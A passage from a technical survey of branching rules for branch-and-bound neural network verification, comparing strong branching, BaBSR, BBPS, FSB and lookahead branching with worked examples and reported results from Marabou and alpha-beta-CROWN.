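Strong branching is more promising in principle on very hard properties, because a rule that shortens every path by a fixed proportion saves more as the tree gets deeper. If it halved the depth of a tree with 24 levels, it would replace almost 17 million splits with about 4,000. That cuts the number of splits by a factor of about 4,000, well above 1,300. At 1.1 seconds per LP, though, the smaller tree would still take more than four months to search. Strong branching saves time only when the tree is large,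 and at these LP speeds a tree that large would take too long to search with either rule.

### Experience with mixed-integer programs

MIP solvers face the same trade-off between a small tree and quick decisions, and their developers have studied it for much longer. Berthold, in *Hybrid Branching*, says that strong branching is effective at keeping the number of subproblems down but takes a lot of time. His slides also show that one of the simplest quick rules, picking the variable whose relaxed value is furthest from a whole number, performs about as badly as choosing at random.

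The standard compromise uses pseudocosts, which solvers have had since the 1970s. A pseudocost records how much the bound rose per unit of change when the solver split on a variable earlier in the search. Suppose a variable has a relaxed value of 0.4, and past splits that pushed it up to 1 raised the bound by an average of 5 per unit. The solver predicts that pushing it up to 1 this time will raise the bound by 0.6 × 5 = 3, without solving an LP. This takes only a few arithmetic operations, but it depends on past splits, which don't exist at the start of the search.

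Achterberg, Koch and Martin (2004), in *Branching rules revisited*, combined strong branching with pseudocosts in a rule called reliability branching. The solver uses strong branching on a variable until it has enough measurements for the pseudocost to be reliable, then uses the pseudocost instead. They reported that this rule outperformed the existing ones in extensive computational experiments. Its success suggests that most of the tests in full strong branching take more time than they save.

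The saving comes mostly from the lower part of the tree, where nearly all the subproblems are. In a full tree with 15 levels of splits, the top five levels contain only 31 of the 32,767 decisions. *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming* describes the state of the art as strong branching at the root and on a few levels below it, and pseudocosts at the remaining nodes.

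Solvers also often cap the number of LP steps in each trial, as the original version of strong branching did. Gamrath notes that the result may then be only a prediction of the child's bound, not a valid bound.

Neither shortcut carries over easily to neural networks. Reliability branching must test a variable at least once to have a measured history for it, and testing every unstable ReLU on the CIFAR-10 Base network once takes the same 48 minutes. Stopping the LP early doesn't help much either. When De Palma and colleagues put a time limit on the LP solver Gurobi, the bounds became much worse and the running time hardly fell, because each step of the algorithm was slow on a problem of this size.

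Tree size can also be a misleading measure of what strong branching achieves. *Measuring the impact of branching rules for mixed-integer programming* separates the subproblems that a rule saves by choosing better from those it saves through side effects. In a verifier, one such side effect is discovering during the trials that a ReLU must be active or inactive. A rule that made the same choices as strong branching without running the trials would miss these savings and produce a larger tree. A better score helps less when the solver rarely runs the trials. The adjusted scores in *Improving Full Strong Branching Decisions by Incorporating Additional Information* reduced the average tree size of reliability branching by 5 to 13 per cent on solved problems, less than half the reduction they achieved with full strong branching.

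### What theory says about tree size

Whether strong branching saves more computation than it uses depends on how much tree size varies between branching rules, and on some problems it hardly varies. Dey and colleagues prove a lower limit for every rule using a vertex cover problem on a graph of m separate triangles. Covering each triangle takes two of its three points, but the relaxation allows half of each point to be chosen, for a total of 1.5. The relaxed optimum is therefore too low by m/2, and every branching rule needs at least 2^(m+1) − 1 subproblems to close the gap. With 20 triangles, that is more than two million. Strong branching would begin by testing 60 candidates, and those tests could not bring the tree below that size.

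At the other extreme, they construct a vertex cover problem on which a reasonable alternative rule produces an exponentially larger tree than strong branching. Once this problem is large enough, strong branching is certain to save more computation than it adds, because the computation per decision grows only in proportion to the number of candidates (apart from the time per LP), while the saving grows exponentially.

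Part of strong branching's advantage on vertex cover comes from avoiding unnecessary splits. If an optimal relaxed solution gives some points a value of exactly 0 or 1, there is always a true optimum that agrees with it on those points, so splitting on them is unnecessary. An LP solver may instead return another optimal solution in which the same points have fractional values, making them look like candidates for splitting. Strong branching can still identify them, because one child's bound doesn't change in the trial. Dey and colleagues prove that it almost never splits on such a point, and that when it does, the search is nearly over. Verification has no equivalent guarantee about relaxed solutions, which can put a ReLU in one phase even though every counterexample needs the other.

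Strong branching can also use more computation and still produce a larger tree, as it does on the problems where splitting only fractional variables makes the tree exponentially larger. In theory, the ratio S₁/S₂ can therefore be huge, close to 1, or far below 1. We can't infer this ratio from the experiments in which strong branching stayed within a factor of two of the smallest tree, because they compare it with the best possible tree rather than with the tree from a rule that needs less computation.

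### What graphics processors change

The LP times above come from ordinary processors, with each LP running on one core. Graphics processors (GPUs) can compute many bounds at once, because bound propagation and some other bounding methods consist of the same matrix operations as running a neural network. De Palma and colleagues built a verifier that takes between 100 and 1,600 subproblems from the list at a time, splits them all, and bounds their children together. When it also updated intermediate bounds, it computed up to 45,000 of those bounds at once.

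They compared LP solving on six processor cores with their own GPU method, Proximal, which approaches the LP's answer step by step and gives a valid bound whenever it stops. Both versions used BaBSR's rule to choose splits. On the Base network, the LP version processed about 5 subproblems per second and the GPU version about 206, including time spent on the rest of the search. At those speeds, the 2,600 bounds of a full strong branching decision would take more than eight minutes with the LP solver and about 13 seconds with Proximal.

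In the thirteen seconds that one strong branching decision takes, the same GPU could bound 2,600 children in the actual search. The time per bound, t, cancels out of this comparison, so strong branching still has to reduce the number of splits by a factor of about 1,300 to break even. The GPU version of BaBSR examined 166,478 subproblems per property on average, which is about 83,000 splits. To match its time, strong branching would have to finish in 64 splits. The time per decision also grows in proportion to the number of candidates. A batch of 300 subproblems normally produces 600 children to bound, but full strong branching would require bounding 780,000.

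Testing splits slows the search least near the root, where there aren't enough open subproblems to keep a GPU busy. A tree needs about nine levels to fill a batch of 300 subproblems, and until then the verifier could run tests on idle GPU capacity. A good choice of split also matters most at these levels. Once the batches are full, each additional test takes time away from the search.

Strong branching becomes much more attractive if the trials use a faster bound than the search does. If a trial bound takes s seconds and a search bound takes t, the verifier spends 2Ks seconds on the trials and then 2t on the children of the chosen split. Ignoring the time that the cheap rule takes to choose, the required reduction falls from K to

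1 + K × s/t.

When De Palma and colleagues compared bounding methods outside the search, their iterative solvers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. If CROWN tested the candidates and an iterative solver bounded the resulting subproblems, s/t would be about 1/1,000. With 1,300 candidates, strong branching would then only have to cut the number of splits by a factor of 2.3 to break even.

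That figure is probably too optimistic. Within the search, a version that relied on CROWN and a similar method processed about 300 subproblems per second, only about 50 per cent more than Proximal, presumably because updating intermediate bounds and other shared work took most of the time. If the trials included all that work too, the required factor would be close to 900. The real figure depends on how much of this work a trial can omit without spoiling the ranking. The faster bounds are also looser. The CROWN version failed to settle 66 per cent of the Base properties within an hour, compared with 20 per cent for Proximal, so a verifier that uses CROWN for its trials will usually need a tighter method for the search itself. The split that looks best with CROWN may not be the best one for that tighter method.

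## Estimating the effect of a split without testing it

BaBSR chooses which ReLU to split without trying any splits. A backward pass of bound propagation already computes how much each unstable ReLU's relaxation reduces the lower bound, and BaBSR uses these amounts to estimate how much each split would raise it. One pass therefore scores every candidate, whereas strong branching would need to compute about 2,600 bounds for the same decision on the CIFAR-10 Base network.

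### Deriving the score

The score comes from a bound propagation method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the method bounds the output a from above by the upper line of the triangle, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), and from below by a parallel line through the origin, a ≥ uz/(u − l). Both lines have slope r = u/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the backward pass has reached a neuron whose output a appears in the bound on f as −λa. With this sign convention, a positive λ means that a larger output lowers f. The verifier replaces a with one of the two lines, which gives

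−λa ≥ −rλz + (ul/(u − l)) · max(λ, 0).

If λ is positive, the verifier must use the upper line, whose constant produces the last term. That term is negative because l is negative, so it lowers the bound. If λ is negative, the verifier uses the lower line, which has no constant.

The input z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias b. The neuron therefore adds two constants to the bound on f:

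−rλb + (ul/(u − l)) · max(λ, 0).

A split changes both. In the inactive child, a = 0 and both constants disappear. In the active child, a = z, so the relaxation constant disappears and the bias contributes −λb. Write t for the amount that the relaxation constant took off the bound:

t = −(ul/(u − l)) · max(λ, 0).

Subtracting the old constants from the new ones gives the estimated gain in each child:

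- inactive child: t + rλb
- active child: t + rλb − λb

The smaller of the two is t + rλb − max(0, λb). BaBSR's score s is the absolute value of this number. With the signs inside the bars reversed, it is the form that De Palma and colleagues give:

s = | max(0, λb) − (u/(u − l)) · λb + (ul/(u − l)) · max(λ, 0) |.

Bunel and colleagues write the same score as |min(rλb, (r − 1)λb) − (ul/(u − l)) · max(λ, 0)|. The verifier splits the unstable ReLU with the highest score.

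For example, let λ = 2, b = 0.5, l = −1 and u = 3. Then r = 0.75, t = 1.5 and λb = 1. The estimated gains are 2.25 in the inactive child and 1.25 in the active one, and the score is 1.25.

Because the signs are reversed, the maximum in De Palma and colleagues' formula for BaBSR picks out the smaller of the two children's gains. As long as that gain is positive, BaBSR ranks splits by a rough version of the worse-child rule. The maximum makes it look as if the score rewards the child that improves more, and De Palma and colleagues imply this when they contrast BaBSR with their own rule, FSB.

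When the smaller estimate is negative, the absolute value makes a predicted fall count as a gain. With λ = −1, b = 1, l = −1 and u = 3, the estimated change is −0.75 in the inactive child and 0.25 in the active one, and BaBSR gives the neuron a score of 0.75. Splitting such a neuron may achieve very little. Because λ is negative, minimising f pushes the neuron's output down, and in a network with one hidden layer the LP already gives that output its correct value. One child then keeps the relaxed solution, so its bound does not improve.

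### The backup score

The quantity t also serves as a score. The triangle's upper line is furthest above the true ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). Multiplying that gap by λ gives t, the most that the upper line's error at this neuron can lower the bound. According to De Palma and colleagues, when the best value of s falls below a threshold, BaBSR instead chooses the neuron with the largest t.

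Switching from s to the backup t helps when the bias term cancels the relaxation term. With λ = 1, b = 1, l = −1 and u = 1, the estimated gains are 1 and 0, so s = 0. But t = 0.5, which shows that the relaxation is still loose there. If the bias is zero, s and t are equal, so the backup provides no new information.

Bunel and colleagues describe a different fallback in their 2020 paper. When every score is close to zero, they suggest choosing the split another way, such as at random with a preference for certain layers. They also found that splitting ReLUs in a large convolutional layer with a small kernel, where each neuron depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer, often did little to improve the overall lower bound. Their verifier therefore considers those ReLUs only when all the other scores are small.

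### What the estimate leaves out

A split changes more than the two constants. Before the split, the neuron passes the weight −rλ back to its input z. Afterwards it passes 0 in the inactive child and −λ in the active one. This changes λ for neurons in earlier layers, which in turn changes their constants and the final coefficients on the network's inputs. BaBSR ignores these effects by calculating the gain as if z were equal to the neuron's bias b.

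Bunel and colleagues considered including the earlier layers, but this would have required two full or partial backward passes for each candidate, which they judged too much computation for a network with many unstable ReLUs. They justified leaving those layers out by observing in their experiments that, when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes, the changes in the two constants usually account for most of the improvement.

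The score also holds the intermediate bounds fixed, so it doesn't include the benefit of a split making later neurons stable. BaBSR updates these bounds only after choosing a split, using the tighter of the bounds given by interval arithmetic and by Wong and Kolter's method.

### Why BaBSR picks the wrong neuron in the example

The two-neuron network from the discussion of strong branching shows that these omissions can lead to a poor split. Its output is f = 2.2 − a₁ − 0.5a₂, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, and neither neuron has a bias. This gives λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.5 and ul/(u − l) = −1 for both, so neuron 1 scores 1 and neuron 2 scores 0.5. BaBSR therefore splits neuron 1, although splitting neuron 2 would finish the proof at once. The backup score also ranks neuron 1 first because both biases are zero.

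| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimated gain, inactive child | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual gain, inactive child | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated gain, active child | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual gain, active child | 0 | 0.5 |

The estimates for neuron 2 are exact. The relaxation reaches its minimum at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where z₂ equals the neuron's bias, 0, so changing the slope at neuron 2 makes no difference at that point.

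At neuron 1, the same point has z₁ = 2. Making the neuron active removes the relaxation constant, which raises the bound by 1. But it also doubles the slope, so the term −0.5z₁ becomes −z₁, which lowers the bound by 1 at that point. The two effects cancel, but BaBSR counts only the first, so it predicts a gain of 1 when the real gain is zero.

Replacing b with the value of z at the relaxed solution would correct the choice, because the smaller estimated gain would then be 0 for neuron 1 and 0.5 for neuron 2. That value of z was already available from the original bound, so the mistake comes from BaBSR's approximation, not from the lack of trial splits.

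### The original tests

Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSR on both of their digit networks, which have 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. They combined randomly chosen test images with several values of ε, from 0.11 to 0.14 for the smaller network and from 0.14 to 0.175 for the larger, so each network had both easy and hard properties. This gave 1,200 properties for the smaller network and 1,000 for the larger. Every verifier ran on a single processor core with a limit of one hour per property.

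The 100-second comparison mentioned earlier served to screen the competitors. The four other verifiers that split ReLUs, which solved nothing, each chose splits differently:

- Planet had no rule for ranking ReLUs.
- Reluplex favoured ReLUs that it had repeatedly tried and failed to make consistent.
- Neurify ranked ReLUs by gradients.
- reluBaB took the first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that had one.

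None of the four methods used BaBSR's bounding method, so these failures don't show how much of BaBSR's advantage came from choosing better splits and how much came from processing each subproblem faster. reluBaB recomputed every intermediate bound with an LP solver, which is very slow on networks of this size. Planet and Reluplex used a different LP solver from BaBSR's, possibly a slower one.

Two competitors, a commercial MIP solver and ERAN, went on to the full sets. The MIP solver received the same intermediate bounds as BaBSR, while ERAN also solves a MIP but computes its intermediate bounds differently. On the smaller network, BaBSR was well ahead of the MIP solver on easy properties, but its lead shrank as the properties became harder, and the MIP solver was slightly ahead on the hardest ones. On the larger network, BaBSR clearly beat the MIP solver at every level of difficulty.

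Bunel and colleagues suspect that the score becomes less reliable after many splits. BaBSR may have looked better on the larger network because LPs there are so slow that the search never got far enough for the score to fail. An hour allows about 21,000 LPs on the smaller network, at 0.17 seconds each, but at most 1,800 on the larger one, where each takes between two and more than five seconds. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring the score's accuracy at different depths.

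BaBSR's score fails clearly on 81 artificial problems called TwinStream. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller random network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a positive constant. The output always equals that constant, so the property is true, but a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately cannot easily establish that the copies cancel. Every neuron has a twin with the same input, so fixing the phase of one also settles the other. BaBSR's score leaves out this effect because it is calculated as if fixing one neuron changed nothing else.

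On the TwinStream problems, BaBSR and reluBaB did worst among the methods that split ReLUs. BaBSRL, a variant that used the same score but computed tighter intermediate bounds for one layer with an LP solver, did better than both. The MIP solver did best. TwinStream is an extreme case with untrained weights, but it shows that a score that is quick to compute can depend heavily on the quality of the intermediate bounds.

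### Carrying the estimate back to the input

A later rule, bound propagation with shortcuts (BBPS), restores much of what BaBSR discards while still avoiding a full backward pass for each candidate. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents BBPS as part of GenBaB, a framework that extends branch and bound to activations other than ReLU and to operations such as multiplication.

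BBPS relies on linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. To find a neuron's limits l and u during the initial verification, bound propagation expresses the neuron's value z in terms of the network's input x:

A̲x + c̲ ≤ z ≤ A̅x + c̅.

Most verifiers need only the resulting numbers l and u, but GenBaB also stores the two linear functions. It then estimates the bound for each child of a candidate split as follows.

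1. Replace the relaxation of the function that z feeds into with the tighter one for that child.
2. Update the linear bound on the final output, which now has the form Az + c. The weights from later layers are unchanged, so the verifier can reuse them.
3. Substitute the stored lower function for z if A is positive, or the upper one if A is negative. This gives a linear function of x.
4. Minimise that function over the input region. If each input can differ from its original value by at most ε, the minimum is the function's value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

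Step 3 is the shortcut because it skips the layers between the neuron and the input. BaBSR goes back only one step from z, keeping the bias b and dropping the terms that depend on the previous layer's outputs.

Keeping those terms corrects the choice in the two-neuron example. BBPS, using only the candidate's own linear term as in the published formula, estimates the bounds of neuron 1's children as 1.7 and −0.3, and neuron 2's as 1.2 and 0.2. The estimates for the two inactive children, 1.7 and 1.2, are too high, since the real bounds are 1.2 and 0.2, but the worse-child rule now selects neuron 2.

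BBPS still misses some effects. GenBaB does not update other neurons' intermediate bounds after a split, so the estimate omits the benefit of making those neurons stable. The stored functions also come from the initial verification, and although they remain valid throughout the search, they do not reflect later splits.

Activations other than ReLU pose a second problem, because zero is no longer the obvious place to split. A sine curve, for example, stays curved on both sides of any point. GenBaB chooses the point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines over the intervals from l to p and from p to u. It does this in advance for a grid of possible limits l and u and stores the results in a table. Building the table took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes, depending on the model, and the verifier can reuse it for every property of that model.

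Shi and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on twelve networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 100 instances per network and a time limit of 300 seconds per instance. They had excluded instances that plain bound propagation could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. Their baseline used a version of BaBSR's score adapted to these activations and always split an interval at its midpoint.

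| Activation | Instances | No splitting | Adapted BaBSR | BBPS | BBPS and chosen split points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sigmoid | 400 | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh | 200 | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine | 300 | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU | 300 | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |

BBPS accounts for most of the improvement over the adapted BaBSR. Across all twelve networks, it raised the number of verified instances from 361 to 531, and the chosen split points added another 27. The gain was largest for sine, where the adapted BaBSR had barely improved on no splitting. On the widest GELU network, however, BBPS alone verified 36 instances, while the adapted BaBSR verified 39.

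None of these twelve networks uses ReLUs, so the table doesn't show how much BBPS would improve on BaBSR on ReLU networks, BaBSR's original setting. In a smaller comparison closer to that setting, Shi and colleagues took models that mix ReLUs with other operations, split only the ReLUs, and compared BBPS with FSB, which bounds the children of a shortlist of candidates. The two rules verified the same number of instances on each of four vision transformers. On a benchmark for planning the output of power plants, BBPS verified 21 of the 22 instances without a known counterexample, and FSB verified 18.

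### Adjusting for the cost of a split

All of these scores estimate how much a split will raise the bound, but not how long the verifier will take to process it. This matters little in GenBaB, which does not update other neurons' intermediate bounds after a split. In a verifier that updates them, a split in an early layer takes longer to process than one in a late layer. De Palma and colleagues ran into this problem when their modified score reduced the number of subproblems but increased the total time.

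MN-BaB, a verifier that Ferrari and others introduced in 2021, addresses it with cost-adjusted branching, which corrects the expected improvement for the computing cost of the split. The principle is to rank candidates by

estimated improvement / expected computing cost.

The adjustment can change the ranking considerably. On the CIFAR-10 Base network, each child of a first-layer split may require 2,248 intermediate bounds as well as the output bound, compared with 200 and the output bound for a second-layer split. If every bound took equally long to compute, a first-layer split would need an estimated improvement about eleven times as large to rank equally. The actual ratio is usually smaller because verifiers compute many intermediate bounds at once and use faster methods for them than for the output.

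Improvement per second is still a greedy measure, because it counts all the time spent on a split but only the immediate improvement. Tighter intermediate bounds benefit every subproblem below the split, so a slow early split may save more time later than it takes. The measure will tend to undervalue such splits.

MN-BaB also estimates the improvement differently. Its relaxation places joint constraints on groups of neurons, which can exclude combinations of outputs that separate triangle relaxations allow. BaBSR's formula has no term for these constraints. As Shi and colleagues note, Ferrari and others' branching rule for MN-BaB, called active constraint score branching, accounts for the effect of the tighter relaxation.

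### Splitting the difference between two runs

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two inputs within ε of each other produce outputs that differ by at most δ. Neither input is fixed, so the verifier has to consider every such pair in the input region. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends BaBSR's approach to such properties in a verifier named SABRE.

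SABRE tracks the difference between the two runs at each neuron. Let d be the difference between the neuron's two inputs and e the difference between its two ReLU outputs. If d lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the relaxation is

l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ e ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

SABRE can split on the sign of d. This gives 0 ≤ e ≤ d when d ≥ 0, and d ≤ e ≤ 0 when d ≤ 0. The original relaxation covers an area of (u − l)²/2 in the plane of d and e, and the two triangles that replace it cover (u² + l²)/2 in total. The split therefore removes u·|l|, which is half of the original area when l = −u.

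Unlike an ordinary ReLU split, this one does not make the chosen neuron exactly linear in each child. Even if d is positive, e can take any value from 0 to d, depending on whether the ReLU is active in both runs, one or neither. SABRE can therefore run out of useful splits without settling the property.

SABRE chooses splits by the same principle as BaBSR. Fukuda and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between the two outputs as a sum of terms, each belonging to one neuron. The verifier calculates these terms when it computes the bound, so it needs almost no extra computation to estimate the effect of splitting a neuron from that neuron's terms.

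SABRE was tested on 817 problems, covering ACAS Xu and networks that classify digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It solved more problems in less time than branch and bound methods that split the neurons of each run individually. Its selection rule also did better than choosing differences at random. This second comparison tests the score more directly than the original BaBSR experiments did, because it changes how the verifier chooses among the same kind of splits.

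## Testing only a shortlist of splits

Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses a quick score to pick a few promising ReLUs in each layer, then runs strong branching's test only on those. De Palma and colleagues introduced it in 2021 with a verifier named BaDNB, and it has since become the standard rule in alpha-beta-CROWN. MIP solvers save time in a similar way. According to its documentation, FICO's commercial solver filters the candidate variables with very fast estimates and then applies strong branching to a limited number of them.

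### How FSB chooses a split

FSB adapts a rule for splitting inputs. The BaBSB verifier tests every input dimension by bounding both halves with Wong and Kolter's method, and picks the dimension whose worse half has the highest bound. This is affordable for a network with five inputs, but testing thousands of ReLUs the same way would take thousands of backward passes. FSB keeps the test and shortens the list of candidates:

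1. Run one backward pass and compute two numbers for every unstable ReLU: a modified version of BaBSR's score s, and BaBSR's backup score t.
2. In each hidden layer, shortlist the ReLU with the highest modified score and the ReLU with the highest t.
3. Bound both children of every shortlisted ReLU with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's method, and keep the higher bound for each child.
4. Split the ReLU whose worse child has the highest bound.

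The modified score replaces the maximum in BaBSR's formula with a minimum:

s_FSB = | min(0, λb) − (u/(u − l)) · λb + (ul/(u − l)) · max(λ, 0) |.

De Palma and colleagues intended this change to favour splits that improve both children, but the formula favours a large improvement in either one. The terms inside the bars are estimated gains with their signs reversed, so the minimum selects the larger of the two gains. A ReLU can therefore score highest because one child improves a lot, even if the other doesn't improve at all.

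Two neurons in the same layer, P and Q, illustrate this. Both have λ = 1. P has b = 1 and limits of −1 and 1, while Q has b = 0 and limits of −1.5 and 1.5.

| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimated gain, inactive child | 1 | 0.75 |
| Estimated gain, active child | 0 | 0.75 |
| BaBSR's score s | 0 | 0.75 |
| FSB's modified score | 1 | 0.75 |
| Backup score t | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The modified score ranks P first, although P's active child gains nothing. The backup score ranks Q first, so both neurons reach the shortlist and the trials determine which one is split. BaBSR uses t only when the best value of s is very low, whereas FSB always uses it to fill part of the shortlist.

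The modified score does correct one fault in BaBSR's. It uses the larger of the two estimated changes, which is never negative, so taking the absolute value can no longer turn a predicted fall into a gain. For the neuron in the previous section with estimated changes of −0.75 and 0.25, BaBSR's score is 0.75 and FSB's is 0.25.

A poor score also does less harm in FSB, because the score only decides which splits are shortlisted. The trials account for effects in earlier layers that BaBSR ignores, and the final step compares splits by the worse of their two children, which favours balanced splits. However, BaDNB computes intermediate bounds only for the original problem, so its trials still omit the benefit of a split making other neurons stable.

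The method extends to other activations that have linear bounds, provided that splitting the activation's input interval makes the relaxation smaller. De Palma and colleagues note that the bounds CROWN uses for sigmoid and tanh meet this condition.

### How many bounds FSB needs

With h hidden layers, the shortlist has at most 2h ReLUs, so FSB bounds at most 4h children per decision. For the CIFAR-10 Base network, which has three hidden layers, the maximum is 12 children, compared with about 2,600 for full strong branching. FSB bounds each child with two methods, so it does at most 24 bound computations, plus the pass that produces the scores. For the Deep network, which has five hidden layers, the maximum is 20 children, compared with roughly 5,600. Widening a layer makes each bound computation slower but does not increase the maximum number of children.

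The saving is just as large on a GPU. For a batch of 300 subproblems on Base, FSB bounds up to 3,600 trial children before the verifier bounds the 600 real ones, whereas full strong branching would bound 780,000 trial children.

FSB therefore has to shrink the tree only slightly to save time. In the earlier break-even formula, 1 + K × s/t, where s is the time for a trial bound and t is the time for a search bound, K is now 6 instead of 1,300. If two propagation passes take 2/1,000 as long as one run of the iterative solver, FSB saves time once it cuts the number of splits by a factor of 1.012. The factor rises to 5 if s/t is based on speeds measured in a full search, where the CROWN version processed only about 50 per cent more subproblems per second. The true factor is probably much nearer 1.012, because the full-search speeds include updating intermediate bounds, which BaDNB avoids.

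### When the shortlist leaves out the best split

The trials can't identify the best ReLU if it isn't on the shortlist. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, splitting neuron 2 finishes the proof at once, while splitting neuron 1 leaves one child at −0.3. Both biases are zero, so the modified score equals t, which is 1 for neuron 1 and 0.5 for neuron 2. Neuron 1 therefore takes both places on the shortlist, and FSB splits it without testing neuron 2.

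The test itself would have made the right choice, so keeping the top two ReLUs by either score would have been enough.

A layer loses a candidate in this way when the two scores agree. The limit per layer can also exclude a strong runner-up in one layer while keeping weak candidates in another. But it ensures that at least one split is tested in every layer with an unstable ReLU, which is useful because the one-pass score omits effects that differ between layers.

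### Looking two splits ahead

A verifier can spend more time on a decision by testing a longer shortlist or by simulating further splits below each candidate. In July 2026, Davis and colleagues proposed lookahead branching, a general procedure that includes FSB as the case with one simulated split. With two simulated splits, it works as follows.

1. Shortlist a fixed number of unstable ReLUs with a cheap score.
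2. Simulate a split on one of them and propagate bounds in both children.
3. In each child, choose a second ReLU with a cheap rule such as BaBSR's, simulate that split too, and propagate bounds in the resulting grandchildren.
4. Combine the results into one score for the candidate, and restore the verifier's state.
5. Repeat for the rest of the shortlist and split the ReLU with the best score.

(The printed pseudocode selects a further ReLU only at the last level, where nothing needs it. This looks like a reversed test, since the text describes the order above.)

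Each candidate requires six rounds of bound propagation, two for its children and four for its grandchildren, so a shortlist of 15 requires 90. The Base network has 1,300 choices for the first split and 1,299 for the second in each child, so testing every pair would require about 6.8 million rounds. Most of the saving comes from using a fast rule to choose the second split.

Davis and colleagues also restricted lookahead to the top of the tree, where one decision affects every subproblem below it. In Marabou, they shortlisted 10 ReLUs and used lookahead on the top five levels, then returned to a rule that needs less computation. Those levels contain at most 31 decisions, so lookahead adds at most 1,860 rounds of propagation. In alpha-beta-CROWN, they shortlisted 15 ReLUs by BaBSR's score, used lookahead for the first five rounds of branching, and then switched to FSB.

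Marabou's shortlist is meant to contain the ReLUs whose phase is most undecided. The published score is max(u/l, l/u), where l and u are a ReLU's lower and upper limits, and the verifier keeps the ReLUs with the highest scores. Taken literally, this rule ranks the most undecided ReLUs last. A ReLU with limits of −1 and 1 scores −1, while a lopsided one with limits of −1 and 3 scores −1/3 and ranks higher. The formula may contain a misprint, or the program may sort in the other direction.

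Marabou then scores the simulated splits by how many ReLUs they stabilise, using the balance formula ab/(a + b + 1) from the earlier section on scores. With two levels of splits, it applies the formula to each pair of grandchildren and then to the two results. If all four grandchildren stabilise 5 ReLUs each, the candidate scores 0.93. If one pair stabilises 9 and 1 instead, the candidate scores 0.45. If any grandchild stabilises none, the candidate scores zero, even if the other three stabilise many.

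In alpha-beta-CROWN, the score for a candidate is

S₀ + γ · S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1),

where S₀ scores the candidate's own split, S⁺ and S⁻ score what follows in its two children, and γ is 0.5. Davis and colleagues describe the ingredients of these scores only in general terms, such as the width of a neuron's limits and its estimated influence on the output.

This formula gives the second split little weight. In the earlier example of a greedy mistake, neuron A had a relative improvement of 0.5 and neuron B only 0.33, but one more split would have finished both of B's children. If the verifier used relative improvement for all three scores, S⁺ and S⁻ would both be 1 for B, adding 0.17 and bringing its total to 0.5. A has 0.5 from its first split alone, so B can at best tie. The verifier would choose B if it scored only the grandchildren. Larger scores reduce the effect of the 1 in the denominator,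 but two equal second-level scores of S never add more than S/4.

### Results in Marabou

Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two of Marabou's branching rules, BaBSR and pseudo-impact. Pseudo-impact is specific to Marabou and updates its estimates during the search. They tested the rules on NAP, which contains properties defined by patterns of neuron activity, NN4Sys, which contains networks used in computer systems, and MNIST networks, which classify handwritten digits. Each instance had a limit of 30 minutes.

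| Benchmark | Instances | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The headline claim of up to 57 per cent more solved instances comes from NAP, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47. Over all six sets, lookahead raised BaBSR's total from 1,192 to 1,228 (about 3 per cent) and pseudo-impact's from 1,174 to 1,201 (about 2 per cent). On the three larger MNIST networks, the changes ranged from three fewer solved instances to six more.

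The NAP result also depends strangely on the settings. With BaBSR and 10 candidates, the number of instances solved varied with the number of levels that used lookahead:

| Levels with lookahead | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NAP instances solved | 36 | 36 | 47 | 36 | 36 | 45 |

Better splits probably do not account for all 17 additional instances, because adding or removing one level loses 11 of them. A longer shortlist did not help either. With five levels, testing 5 candidates also solved 47 instances, but testing 20 solved only 39. The improvement from 30 to 36 is more convincing than the rest because it appears in every setting.

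This reading assumes that "lookahead depth" in the table means the number of tree levels that use lookahead. Davis and colleagues use the same term for the number of successive splits simulated below a candidate, which was always two in their main experiments. The entry for a depth of five matches the main result exactly, which supports the assumption. In an earlier draft, they also used the term for the number of lookahead rounds in alpha-beta-CROWN. No experiment varies only the number of simulated splits, so the benefit of simulating a second split is unknown.

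Lookahead takes too long on easy problems. One NAP instance took 0.22 seconds without it and 2.48 seconds with it, with 87.5 per cent of the longer run spent in the lookahead phase. On a hard NN4Sys instance, lookahead cut the total time from 538 seconds to 66, of which the lookahead phase took 7 seconds, or 10.6 per cent. A verifier could avoid much of the lost time by starting with a fast rule and using lookahead only if the problem is still unsolved after the first few seconds, although by then the fast rule would already have chosen the most important splits.

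### Results in alpha-beta-CROWN

Davis and colleagues used filtered smart branching (FSB) as the comparison in alpha-beta-CROWN. This verifier first searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, so it never branches on many instances. They therefore report separate results for true properties that needed branching.

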